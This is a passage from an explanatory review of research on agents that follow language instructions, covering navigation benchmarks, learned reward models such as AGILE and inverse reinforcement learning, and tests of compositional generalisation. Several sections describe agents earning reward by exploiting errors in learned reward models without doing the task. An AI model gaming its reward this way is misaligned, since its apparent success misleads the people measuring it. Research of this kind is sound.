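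Krantz and his co-authors rebuilt the task in 3D reconstructions of the same buildings. Their agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. It has a forward-facing camera that also measures depth, but it doesn't know its position. The average route takes about 56 actions, compared with four to six moves on the graph. The researchers could transfer only 77 per cent of the Room-to-Room paths, because some of the others crossed holes in the reconstruction or places where somebody had moved a chair between photographs.

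Walking in a random direction succeeded about 3 per cent of the time, down from 16.3 per cent on the graph. The best trained agent reached the goal 32 per cent of the time in new buildings. Some methods that had helped on the graph no longer helped reliably. Adding machine-written instructions to the training data, as Fried and colleagues had done, lowered a comparable agent's success rate from 23 to 21 per cent, although the best agent used them in combination with other methods. Without depth measurements, a simpler agent's success rate fell from 20 to 4 per cent.

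The original benchmark used somewhat different paths, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Krantz and colleagues converted their best agent's movements back into paths on the graph and submitted them to the Room-to-Room test. The agent succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a version of Wang's agent, which had a similar design, and 51 per cent for the best system they listed.

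This comparison exaggerates the gap. The agent automatically failed on the roughly one-fifth of paths that were impossible in the reconstructions, and converting its movements introduced further errors. The researchers estimate that these two effects lowered its SPL by about 10 points. Without them, it would have scored about 31 instead of 21, still below the 38 of Wang's agent. Much of the earlier progress therefore depended on the graph and would not have carried over to a robot that had to find its own way between viewpoints.

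### Scores in 2026

On the original graph, agents have come fairly close to people. *P3Nav* (2026), a system that trains perception, prediction and planning together, reached 76 per cent success in the new validation buildings of Room-to-Room. People reached 86.4 per cent, but in the separate test buildings, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. On Room-Across-Room, P3Nav reached 69.2 per cent success with an nDTW of 70.2.

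Scores in the continuous versions are lower, but they have about doubled since 2020. BudVLN, the system in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026), uses a single colour camera without depth, a setup with which the 2020 agents would have performed very poorly. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy built on a pre-trained model of images and text. It handles other robot tasks as well as navigation. The more specialised system in *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the highest scores of the three. Its policy makes large moves over a topological graph, which represents places and the connections between them. The continuous task doesn't supply this graph.

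| System | Room-to-Room, continuous | Room-Across-Room, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent of Krantz and colleagues, 2020 | 32% | – |
| BudVLN | 57.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-VLA | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Topological-graph policy | 68.1% | 62.3% |

The topological-graph policy learned mostly by imitation, which brought it to 65.1 per cent on Room-to-Room. Reinforcement learning then added three points. Wang and colleagues used the same order of training in 2018.

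A perfect agent might not score 100 per cent on these tests. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) presents a small model that scored 40.8 per cent on the English part of continuous Room-Across-Room. In that evaluation, 99 of the 3,669 goals were impossible to reach in the simulator, and the score counts them as failures.

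Researchers now commonly report fidelity alongside success, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists both nDTW and SDTW among its measures. But even an agent that stays on the recorded route may be following visual cues, such as an open doorway, instead of the words. In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested for this at 3,252 forks where two recorded routes separate. They brought the agent to the fork along one of the routes and gave it an instruction that described the path so far and then one of the two branches. They changed only the part about the branch and compared the agent's next four actions under the two versions.

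The researchers ran this test on four vision-language-action models, whose published success rates on continuous Room-Across-Room were all between 51 and 57 per cent. Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate, at 56.1 per cent, but responded least to a change in instructions, producing the same actions for both at 86 per cent of the forks. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4 per cent, did so at 32 per cent of them. The researchers also checked whether each branch's correct actions became more probable when the instruction described that branch. This held for both branches at 80 per cent of the forks for StreamVLN and 29 per cent for Uni-NaVid, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. Some of the recombined instructions may be ambiguous, and four actions can be too few to show a choice that the agent makes later, but these limits applied to all four models.

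## Who decided whether an instruction had been carried out?

In Room-to-Room and the *Doom* rooms, the right answer to each task was already recorded, so a program could judge success without interpreting the instruction. Without such a record, the designer has to write the full interpreter that Bahdanau and colleagues described before training an agent to follow instructions. They expected this to take a lot of engineering at best. For ordinary English, which is ambiguous, they thought it would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

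Even in the researchers' own small grid world, the meaning of an instruction could be unclear. One instruction was to put a red circle north of a blue square. A circle in the top right corner is arguably north of a square in the bottom left, but the researchers decided, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the cell immediately above the square. An agent trained on that reward learns the same narrow sense of "north".

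In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) wrote a new library of templates to check whether an agent had obeyed commands in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to get past a skull and several deadly drops to reach a key. An ordinary reinforcement learner scored 0 in this game after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. The researchers first rewarded their agent simply for reaching places in the first room that they had picked by hand. This got the agent further, but only because they already knew which places mattered.

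### Translating commands into reward functions

In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues tried to have a system learn part of how to interpret commands. Earlier systems had translated commands into sequences of actions, which often suited only one situation. This one translated a command into a reward function and used a planner to find the actions. It learned from demonstrations of people's commands being carried out, and what it learned transferred to new environments and to a robot with different actions.

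A closely related system, which MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues present in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, shows how the translation works. The designer writes reward functions with blanks in them, such as

R = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r), and 0 otherwise

where ?o stands for some movable object and ?r for some room. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" should select this template and add two constraints, isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r). In a house with one yellow chair, one blue chair and one red room, only one way of filling the blanks satisfies both.

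The constraints are meant to keep the translation from depending on a particular house. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, explain that a system trained in a house where room 1 is always blue could learn to translate "the blue room" as room 1. If the blue and green rooms were then swapped, it would go to the wrong room.

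To choose a template k and constraints c, the system borrows a statistical model from machine translation. It treats English as one language and strings such as "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room" as the other. The probability that instruction l, given in state s, refers to task t is

Pr(t | l, s) ∝ Σₖ Pr(k | s) Pr(t | s, k) Σ꜀ Pr(c | s, k, t) Pr(l | k, c)

The first three probabilities are spread evenly over whatever is possible in that state. The system learns only the last one, the probability that a person would use these words for this template and these constraints.

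In the experiment with reward and punishment, one of the researchers gave the agent seven commands and responded to its actions as it tried to carry them out. The agent interpreted the last three commands correctly without correction. But the scene for each of those three commands contained only one movable object, so the agent could succeed without knowing what "purple bag" meant, as long as it recognised the room.

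The designer had supplied two templates, one for going to a room and one for taking an object there, so a command such as "tidy the room" could not be translated. In *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018) instead expressed the goal in lambda calculus, which allows more varied combinations but still relies on a symbolic description of the world.

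A fixed set of reward functions can also discard part of an instruction. Arumugam and colleagues wanted their robot to understand both broad and detailed commands. They paired one detailed command, "Go three down, four over, two up", with the reward function for being in the green room. The robot would earn that reward by any route to the green room, and in a house with a different layout, the same reward function would send it somewhere the directions didn't lead.

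### Learning to recognise the result

Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the checking program with a neural network. Their method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), needs a dataset of instructions paired with pictures of states that satisfy them. It doesn't need demonstrations of how to reach those states. A reward model, D(l, s), estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction l, and the agent's reward at each step is

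r̂(s, l) = 1 if D(l, s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This has the same form as the simplest instruction reward, with the network's estimate in place of the true goal set G(l).

The reward model also needs examples of failure, which it gets from the agent. Every state the agent passes through goes into a buffer, together with the instruction it was following, and the model treats these pairs as failures. It learns by minimising

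L = −E[log D(l, g)] − E[log(1 − D(l, s))]

where the first average is over the correct pairs in the dataset and the second is over the pairs in the buffer. If the model gives a correct pair a probability of 0.9, that pair contributes about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3. The two networks train at the same time, so as the agent gets better at producing states that look right, the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

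### When success counts as failure

In this scheme, a good agent fills the buffer with correct states. The reward model then learns to reject those states, so the agent is no longer rewarded for reaching them.

A made-up example shows how badly this can go. An instruction has ten correct arrangements, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. The agent has learned to build one of them. It finishes after 10 of the 30 steps in an episode and stays put, so that 80 of the 120 states from four episodes are correct. For any state, the loss is lowest when

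D(l, s) = p / (p + n)

where p is the state's share of the correct examples and n is its share of the supposed failures. For the agent's favourite arrangement, p is 0.1 and n is 80/120, so D should fall to 0.13. The arrangement is correct, but it no longer earns a reward.

Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the states in the buffer by the score from the reward model, D, discarded the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and used only the remaining share, ρ, as failures. In the example below, the reward model still ranks the correct states above the others when this filtering starts.

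| Share kept as failures (ρ) | Correct states among those kept | D for the agent's arrangement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 of 120 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 of 60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 of 30 | Close to 1 | 1 |

With ρ at 25 per cent, the method also discards 10 of the 40 genuine failures. The model could have learned the most from these because they look most like successes. If ρ is too low, the model may never learn to tell a near miss from a success.

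The experiments followed this pattern. With higher values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first but started to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ at 25 per cent, its performance stayed stable. The researchers recommend tuning ρ for each task, which requires some way of measuring whether the agent is really succeeding.

### How well AGILE worked

The first test used the grid world with 990 instructions, written in a formal language rather than English. The researchers wrote a true reward function for comparison. The AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward, which was also trained to predict rewards, as Hermann's agents were, reached 99.9 per cent. A version of AGILE whose networks processed the instruction as a sequence of symbols, with no built-in grammar, reached 97.5 per cent. When the researchers withheld a tenth of the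 instructions from training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest.

AGILE even learned faster than an agent that had the true reward but no prediction task. Early in training, between 20 and 50 per cent of the rewards the model gave, depending on ρ, were for instructions the agent had not carried out. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistaken rewards gave the agent something to learn from before it could complete a task, and that rewards became harder to earn as the model improved.

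The method needed many examples. The agent succeeded about 60 per cent of the time with 8,000 examples, and its best results took more than 100,000. In this test, a program could supply them. If people had to find or label that many pictures, the work might take longer than writing the checking program.

The second test came closer to the purpose of AGILE. Its 36 instructions asked for arrangements of four blocks, such as a line, a circle or a snake, sometimes in a particular colour. The researchers never wrote a reward function for this task. They trained the reward model on 100,000 correct states, about 0.03 per cent of the roughly 390 million that satisfied one of the instructions, and then judged the final states of 200 episodes themselves. The agent had built the right arrangement in 58 per cent of them. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it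 needed, and 24 per cent when there were four more of another colour. In the crowded episodes it usually headed for the right shape, but the other blocks got in its way and it couldn't recover, which points to a weakness in the policy more than in the reward model.

To produce the 100,000 examples, the researchers wrote a program that drew each shape in random positions, orientations and colours. This spared them from writing a program to recognise a snake, and generating examples is often easier than checking them. The program still determined what counted as a snake, including whether a mirror image did. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that people could label pictures instead, but someone would still have to decide what counts.

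They also tested whether the reward model would still be useful if the world changed. After training, they made all red squares impossible to move. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98 to 52 per cent, because the policy kept trying methods that no longer worked. When they trained the policy further with the reward model frozen, success partly recovered, to 69.3 per cent. The reward model could still recognise the goal, so the agent could look for other ways to reach it.

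### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Fu and colleagues expected rewards to transfer to new houses better than policies do, and they tested this in simulated homes. Their method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. They assume that a demonstrator is more likely to take a path the higher its return:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

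Here τ is a path and r(τ) is its total discounted reward. To make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible, the method changes the weights θ of the reward network in the direction

Σ [μ_demo(s, a) − μ_θ(s, a)] ∂r_θ(o(s), a, l)/∂θ

where the sum runs over all states and actions. μ_demo measures how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, μ_θ measures how often the best policy under the current reward would do so, and o(s) is what the agent sees there.

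For the command "go to the cup", again with invented numbers, the demonstrators spend 60 per cent of their steps beside the cup and 5 per cent beside the sofa. The best policy under the current reward would spend 20 per cent beside the cup and 50 per cent beside the sofa. The demonstrators' frequency minus the policy's is +0.4 for the cup, so the update raises the reward for that view of the cup. The difference is −0.45 for the sofa, so the update lowers the reward there. The updates stop once the two sets of frequencies match. A single network handles every house and command, so a change made for one cup also affects the reward for similar views elsewhere.

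Calculating μ_θ requires recomputing the best policy after every update. Fu and colleagues made this feasible by training only in houses divided into a grid, where they knew the result of every action and could compute the best policy exactly. Once trained, the reward function takes only the agent's view, its action and the command as input, so in principle a robot could use it in an unmapped house.

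The commands came from two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y". The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with 10 demonstrations for each task. The agent's view showed all four directions and labelled everything in it by type, so the network didn't have to learn to recognise objects in photographs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. For every row except the first two, the researchers used full knowledge of the house to compute the exact best policy for the learned reward.

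| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE, with a policy learned by trial and error | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial reward model, exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward model trained on the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

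The reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning transferred better to new houses, where it led to success about four times as often as the copied policy did. However, the comparison favours the learned reward, because the planner using it had a complete model of each new house, while the copied policy had to act on its observations.

When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with an agent that learned from the same reward by trial and error, the agent completed only 8.0 per cent of the tasks in new houses, about the same as the copied policy. Most of the difficulty was exploration, since even an agent using the reward model trained on true rewards completed only 9.2 per cent. The researchers then added a shaping term to guide the agent, which they could calculate only because they knew the layout. This raised completion to 57.5 per cent with the reward model trained on true rewards,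 but to only 14.9 per cent with the one from inverse reinforcement learning.

This second gap comes from the learned reward itself. Fu and colleagues found that it had small, meaningless variations from place to place. An exact planner ignores them if the reward at the goal is large enough. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal has only these variations to guide it, so it can settle in an irrelevant spot where the reward is slightly higher. Their experiments therefore support the claim that a reward function carries over to new houses, but not that an agent can readily learn from it there.

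### Using language as a hint

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) gave the reward model a smaller role. Their agent played *Montezuma's Revenge* and received a programmed reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal position. The reward model used the instruction only to give extra rewards along the way.

To train the reward model, they cut recordings of people playing the game into three-second clips and collected 6,870 descriptions from online workers. Some were of little use, such as "wait" and "ladder dwon and running this away". The model learned to judge whether a description was related to a clip, but it didn't see the screen. It received only f, a list of how often the player had used each of the game's 18 actions. From the model's probabilities for "related" and "unrelated", the researchers calculated a potential and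 an extra reward:

φ(f) = p_related(f) − p_unrelated(f)

R_lang = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

If φ falls back, the agent loses roughly what it gained, as with the progress reward for the block-moving agent. Goyal and colleagues proved that any policy that is best under the original reward remains best with this addition. In theory, then, a mistake by the reward model can slow the agent's learning but can't make a wrong outcome worth more than the right one.

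Across 15 tasks, the agent with language completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, and the agent without it completed 903. The paper describes this as a 60 per cent improvement, but these figures give 69 per cent. Language made learning significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

On the task where language did harm, one description was "go down the rope and to the bottom", but the model's score for the agent's actions rose more with moves to the right or left than with moves down. On another task, the agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. One of the three people who described it left out the ladder. With that description, the model's score fell as the agent moved down more often, so the extra reward discouraged a necessary step. Language brought no significant benefit there, but it helped with the two descriptions that mentioned the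 ladder.

Counting actions was enough for many of these tasks because most objects in the game can be used in only one way. But counts can't distinguish between approaching one ladder and another, or between jumping before and after climbing. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) therefore trained a model on video of a simulated robot arm from three cameras. If the video matches the description, the score the model is trained to predict rises as the video plays, reaching 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. If it doesn't match, the score falls to −0.5 and −1 at the same points.

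The researchers tested the model in 39 scenes but compared rewards only in the 16 where a detailed hand-written reward had clearly beaten a simple reward for success. In those scenes, adding language to the detailed reward raised the average number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9. Adding language to the simple reward also helped. A version that ignored word order did at least as well, at 138.3, so the model was mostly identifying which of 13 tasks the words referred to.

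### Errors in the examples and in the reward model

When a scene held several objects, Goyal and colleagues made mismatched examples for PixL2R by pairing the video with a description of a task that involved another object in the scene. A random description of another task would usually have mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene. The model could then have learned to check whether a button was present instead of whether the robot was pressing it, and an agent would have received the same score for pressing the button as for leaving it alone.

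The people who wrote the descriptions also introduced errors. For one task, the dataset includes both "Close the door" and "Open the door". The model received both as correct, whereas a programmer writing the checking program would have had to choose one.

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, found a more serious problem with learned rewards when they tested them on the human-written directions of Room-to-Room. In new buildings, an agent that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25.3 per cent for AGILE and 21.6 per cent for a version of Fu's method that learned by trial and error.

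Zhou and Small's own method trained a network to describe routes in words, much like Fried's speaker. After each attempt, this network generated directions for the route the agent had taken, and the method gave the reward model this pair as a correct example. Success in buildings the agent had trained in fell from 44.9 to 42.7 per cent, even though the reward model had trained on many more routes and sentences. The machine-written directions appeared only among the correct examples, so the reward model had learned to recognise them and gave high rewards whatever the agent did.

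The researchers fixed this by also writing new directions for the demonstrated routes, giving these to the agent as instructions, and adding its attempts to the set of failures. The model could then no longer separate success from failure by the style of the sentence. The agent's success rate rose to 50.4 per cent. It reached 53.0 per cent when the agent also practised on directions written for its own earlier routes, and this full version reached 35.7 per cent in new buildings.

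An agent can also receive reward without finishing the task if the reward model has learned the task wrongly. In Fu's experiments with tasks that involved moving an object, the learned reward functions often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination while still holding the object, so a planner maximising that reward had no reason to put it down. Fu and colleagues describe this as a common error and link it to the lower success rate on these tasks.

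AGILE has some protection against this, because any wrong state that the agent keeps visiting goes into the buffer as a failure. But the method assumes that the highest-scoring states are successes and discards them. States that the model wrongly classifies as successes also score highly, so AGILE could discard the evidence needed to correct the mistake. The shaping method is safer because the programmed reward still defines the task, but it requires the program that AGILE was meant to replace.

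A high score from the reward model does not show that an agent is doing the task, since an agent that exploits the model's errors also scores highly. For the block arrangements, Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten pairs of agent and reward model and picked the pair whose agent earned the most reward from its model. They had to look at the blocks to find out whether that agent had built the shapes.

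## Did agents understand instructions they had not been trained on?

An agent could practise only a small share of the instructions people might give it, whether its reward came from a program or a learned model. Researchers therefore tested trained agents on something new, which could mean at least four things. The examples below are for an agent that has learned to follow "go to the red ladder" and "go to the blue chair".

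| What is new | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | "Go to the red ladder" in a room with another layout | To recognise the ladder and find a way to it |
| The combination of words | "Go to the blue ladder" | To have learned what "blue" and "ladder" each contribute |
| The wording | "Walk over to the ladder that's red" | To respond as it would to the familiar sentence |
| A word | "Go to the red stool" | Some other source for the link between "stool" and stools |

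Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. A network that stored each sentence as a single symbol could find the red ladder in any room, but it couldn't follow an instruction to find a blue one. If it had learned "blue" and "ladder" separately, it could find the blue ladder, but a new word such as "stool" would still be an arbitrary string. Rewording is the easiest of the four for people because they already know English, but it is one of the hardest for an agent that learned its language from scratch, since nothing in its training connects "walk over to" with "go to".

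### How much practice near-perfect obedience took

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training an agent needed to follow simple instructions reliably. The agent moves through a grid of rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours, and sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. A small grammar generates the instructions from four actions: going to an object, picking it up, opening a door, and putting one object next to another. A description can include a colour and a position, such as "behind you", and one instruction can link up to four actions. The grammar can generate 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. A program checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction, and accepts any red door if the instruction was to go to "a red door".

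The tasks come in 19 levels. The easiest has one object in an empty room, and the hardest, BossLevel, combines everything, including locked doors whose keys the instruction may not mention. After imitating a million demonstrations per level from a hand-written program, the network succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on 11 levels, but 77 per cent of the time on BossLevel.

For six of the easier levels, the researchers estimated how much training an agent needed to reach 99 per cent. The table shows five of these estimates.

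| Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement-learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to the red ball among assorted objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
| Go to a named object in a nine-room maze | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

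The first two tasks don't require the agent to understand the instruction, because the target is always the red ball. Training first on named objects in one room roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed for the maze. But training first on a maze with a single object, which taught the agent to navigate but didn't teach it any words, didn't help. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that training would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically teach the agent.

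The same generator produced the training and test tasks for each level, so these results mostly show how well agents handled new scenes. An agent could reach 99 per cent without being tested on any kind of instruction that the researchers had deliberately withheld from training.

### Withholding combinations on purpose

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on combinations withheld from training. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes LTURN JUMP. The network only translates one string into another, with no room or objects to act on.

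When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best one translated 99.8 per cent of the rest correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself, together with all the commands for walking, running and looking. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent. The training data showed how the action LTURN combines with other actions, because it also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only by itself.

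Adding 32 different "jump" combinations to the training data raised the score to 88.4 per cent. Lake and Baroni took this as evidence that the networks generalise well from many similar examples but don't extract a rule. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network produced only 20.8 per cent of longer ones correctly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

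*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) added a grid world to SCAN, creating grounded SCAN, or gSCAN. The agent receives a symbolic description of a grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The meaning of "the small circle" now depends on which other circles are present. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy, so the agent has to push them twice to move them one square.

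The researchers trained a standard neural network on more than 300,000 demonstrations and tested it on several kinds of example withheld from training. They also tried GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping words that occur in similar sentences. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were correct from start to finish.

| Test | Standard network | With GECA |
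|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions in new scenes | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| Yellow squares, never before described by colour | 55.0 | 34.9 |
| Red squares, never before the target | 23.5 | 78.8 |
| Target to the south-west, a direction absent from training | 0 | 0 |
| "Small" for a circle never before called small | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Pushing a heavy square it had only pulled | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 |
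| "Cautiously", after 50 examples | 4.6 | – |
| Pulling "while spinning", both familiar separately | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| Longer action sequences | 2.1 | – |

The standard network passed only the tests with familiar instructions and with the heavy square. GECA also helped with red squares, since swapping words in "red circle" and "yellow square" produces "red square". The results for yellow squares had a standard deviation of 39 points across training runs, so the averages mean little.

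The score for "small" looks better than it is. When the instruction also gave the circle's colour, the network succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between the two circles of that colour in each scene would have done about as well.

In the south-west failure, the agent usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. This had little to do with language, since every word was familiar and the network's attention (the weights it gave to different squares) was on the correct square. A new scene alone can therefore make an agent fail if it requires an unfamiliar sequence of movements.

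A different network design overcame many of these failures. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a general-purpose Transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another, and let it relate words directly to parts of the scene. It did well on most of the gSCAN tests, better than networks built for such problems, but still needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

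### Building analogies into the training

Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier added a training objective that encouraged recombination. Their agent lived in a *Minecraft* world and learned tasks such as visiting a pig or picking up a sheep. It received each task as a pair of labels, like [Pick up, Sheep], rather than as a sentence. The network turns a task A into a list of numbers, φ(A), and the difference between two tasks is

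Δ(A, B) = φ(A) − φ(B)

The objective is a weighted sum of three losses:

L_sim = E[‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖²], when A is to B as C is to D

L_dis = E[max(0, τ_dis − ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖)²], when it isn't

L_diff = E[max(0, τ_diff − ‖Δ(A, B)‖)²], when A and B are different tasks

The first loss is small when the step from "visit pig" to "visit sheep" is the same as the step from "pick up pig" to "pick up sheep". It would also be small if the network gave every task the same numbers. The other two losses prevent this by keeping unrelated steps at least τ_dis apart and different tasks at least τ_diff apart.

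Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "visit pig" is at (0, 0), "visit sheep" at (2, 0) and "pick up pig" at (0, 1). The analogy then puts "pick up sheep" at (2, 1). If the network currently puts it at (2, 0.4), the first loss is 0.6² = 0.36, and training moves it towards (2, 1). This calculation uses only the labels, so it can position a task the agent has never practised.

The agent completed 34.8 per cent of tasks with unseen action-object pairs without the analogy objective and 99.5 per cent with it. When tasks also specified how many times to repeat an action, and some of the numbers were new, success rose from 24.9 to 94.5 per cent. The gains were large, but the researchers had to specify which tasks were analogous. In a third test, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others. Success with unseen kinds rose from 2.2 to 99.7 per cent, but the researchers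 had drawn analogies only within each group, so the agent had been given information about how to treat the new objects.

Oh and colleagues also trained a controller to read a list of simple sentences and choose the next task. After training on lists of four instructions, it completed whole lists of 20 familiar instructions 75 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent when some were new. A single network that both chose and carried out the tasks never completed a list of 20.

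### Learning a word in one use and obeying it in another

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) tested new combinations and new words separately in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*. In their maze, XWORLD, the agent follows commands and answers questions with a single word. For the new-word test, the researchers removed words such as "watermelon" from all training commands and questions but kept them as answers. The agent might learn to answer "watermelon" when asked what is to the north, and later receive its first command to go to the watermelon.

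To make this transfer possible, they used each word as a detector. The score for a word at location i is

score(i, word) = hᵢ · (x ∘ u)

where hᵢ is a list of image features at that location, u is the list of numbers for the word, and x selects the relevant features, such as those for colour. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. To answer a question, the agent looks at one location and finds the word with the highest score. For a command, it takes the word and searches for the location. Learning "watermelon" as an answer therefore also trains the detector that the command needs.

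The agent completed 90.5 per cent of navigation commands when no words or combinations were withheld from training. When the researchers withheld half of the word pairs, it completed 84.3 per cent of the commands that used them. When they withheld half of the object words, it completed 85.2 per cent of the commands containing those words, and it still completed about 60 per cent when they withheld nine tenths. Two comparison models performed much better on new combinations than on new words. Withholding only an eighth of the object words reduced their navigation success by up to 80 per cent.

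This is good evidence that an agent can learn a word in one use and understand it in another. But the word was new only in commands, since the agent had already learned it from answers paired with images. The agent would not have understood a word it had never encountered in any form.

### Richer worlds and better generalisation

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, got good results from an ordinary network with no special objective or detector. In a simulated 3D room, they trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others on command almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or tray more than 90 per cent of the time, although it had only been trained to lift those objects. In gSCAN, too, the only kind of withheld combination that the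 standard network handled well was a familiar action applied to a familiar object. Lifting in this simulator doesn't depend on an object's shape, which makes the transfer easier than it would be for a robot.

Negation was harder. The agent had to choose between two objects after an instruction such as "find not a box". After practising negation with only six words, it chose correctly for other words 40 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. With 40 words it reached 60 per cent, and with 100 words 78 per cent. The researchers suspect that an agent trained on few words learns "not a box" as a name for the other objects it practised with, and so avoids unfamiliar ones.

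Another experiment compared a 3D room with a grid seen from above, using the same ten objects. The agent practised putting three of the objects on a bed, then had to put the other seven there.

| World | Success with the seven withheld objects |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 63% |

All three agents scored 93 per cent or more on their training tasks, so most of the difference in generalisation came from how the agents saw the world. In another experiment, which tested pairs of colour and shape withheld from training, an agent that could move around the objects chose correctly every time. A similar network that saw only a still image was right 80 per cent of the time. Hill and colleagues suggest that seeing an object from many angles works like extra training data. Part of the disagreement over whether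 neural networks can recombine words may therefore come from testing them in simplified worlds.

### From templates to people's own words

All of these agents learned from template language or labels. Human language differs from templates more in wording and vocabulary than in combinations. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020), the templates for one task contained 19 different words, while people giving the same instructions used 180. Some of the instructions they typed contained misspellings, such as "Keep the cup in atub".

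The researchers wanted to keep training on templates, which were easy to produce, but let people phrase instructions freely afterwards. They used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to turn instructions into numbers. They then trained the rest of the agent on templates by reinforcement learning. They left BERT's weights unchanged because further training on such repetitive sentences would have fitted BERT too closely to them. Finally, they tested the agent on synonyms and on instructions that people had typed. With this work, pre-trained language models entered the method, although the rest of the agent still learned from scratch.

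In the finding task, the agent had to lift one of two objects after an instruction like "Find a pillow". To collect human wording, the researchers showed people a room with a single object and asked what they had found. In the putting task, the room held a bed, a tray and three small objects, and the template instructions were of the form "Put a mug on the tray". The researchers showed people a red object and a white one, and told them to ask somebody to put the red one on the white one without mentioning the colours.

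The table gives success rates in per cent. In the putting task, the synonyms replaced both nouns. For "typing errors", the researchers randomly replaced about one in a hundred letters in the training instructions with the character on a neighbouring key.

| Agent | Finding: template / synonyms / people | Putting: template / synonyms / people |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at random | 50 / 50 / 50 | 17 / 17 / 17 |
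| No pre-training | 89 / 57 / 66 | 98 / 10 / 42 |
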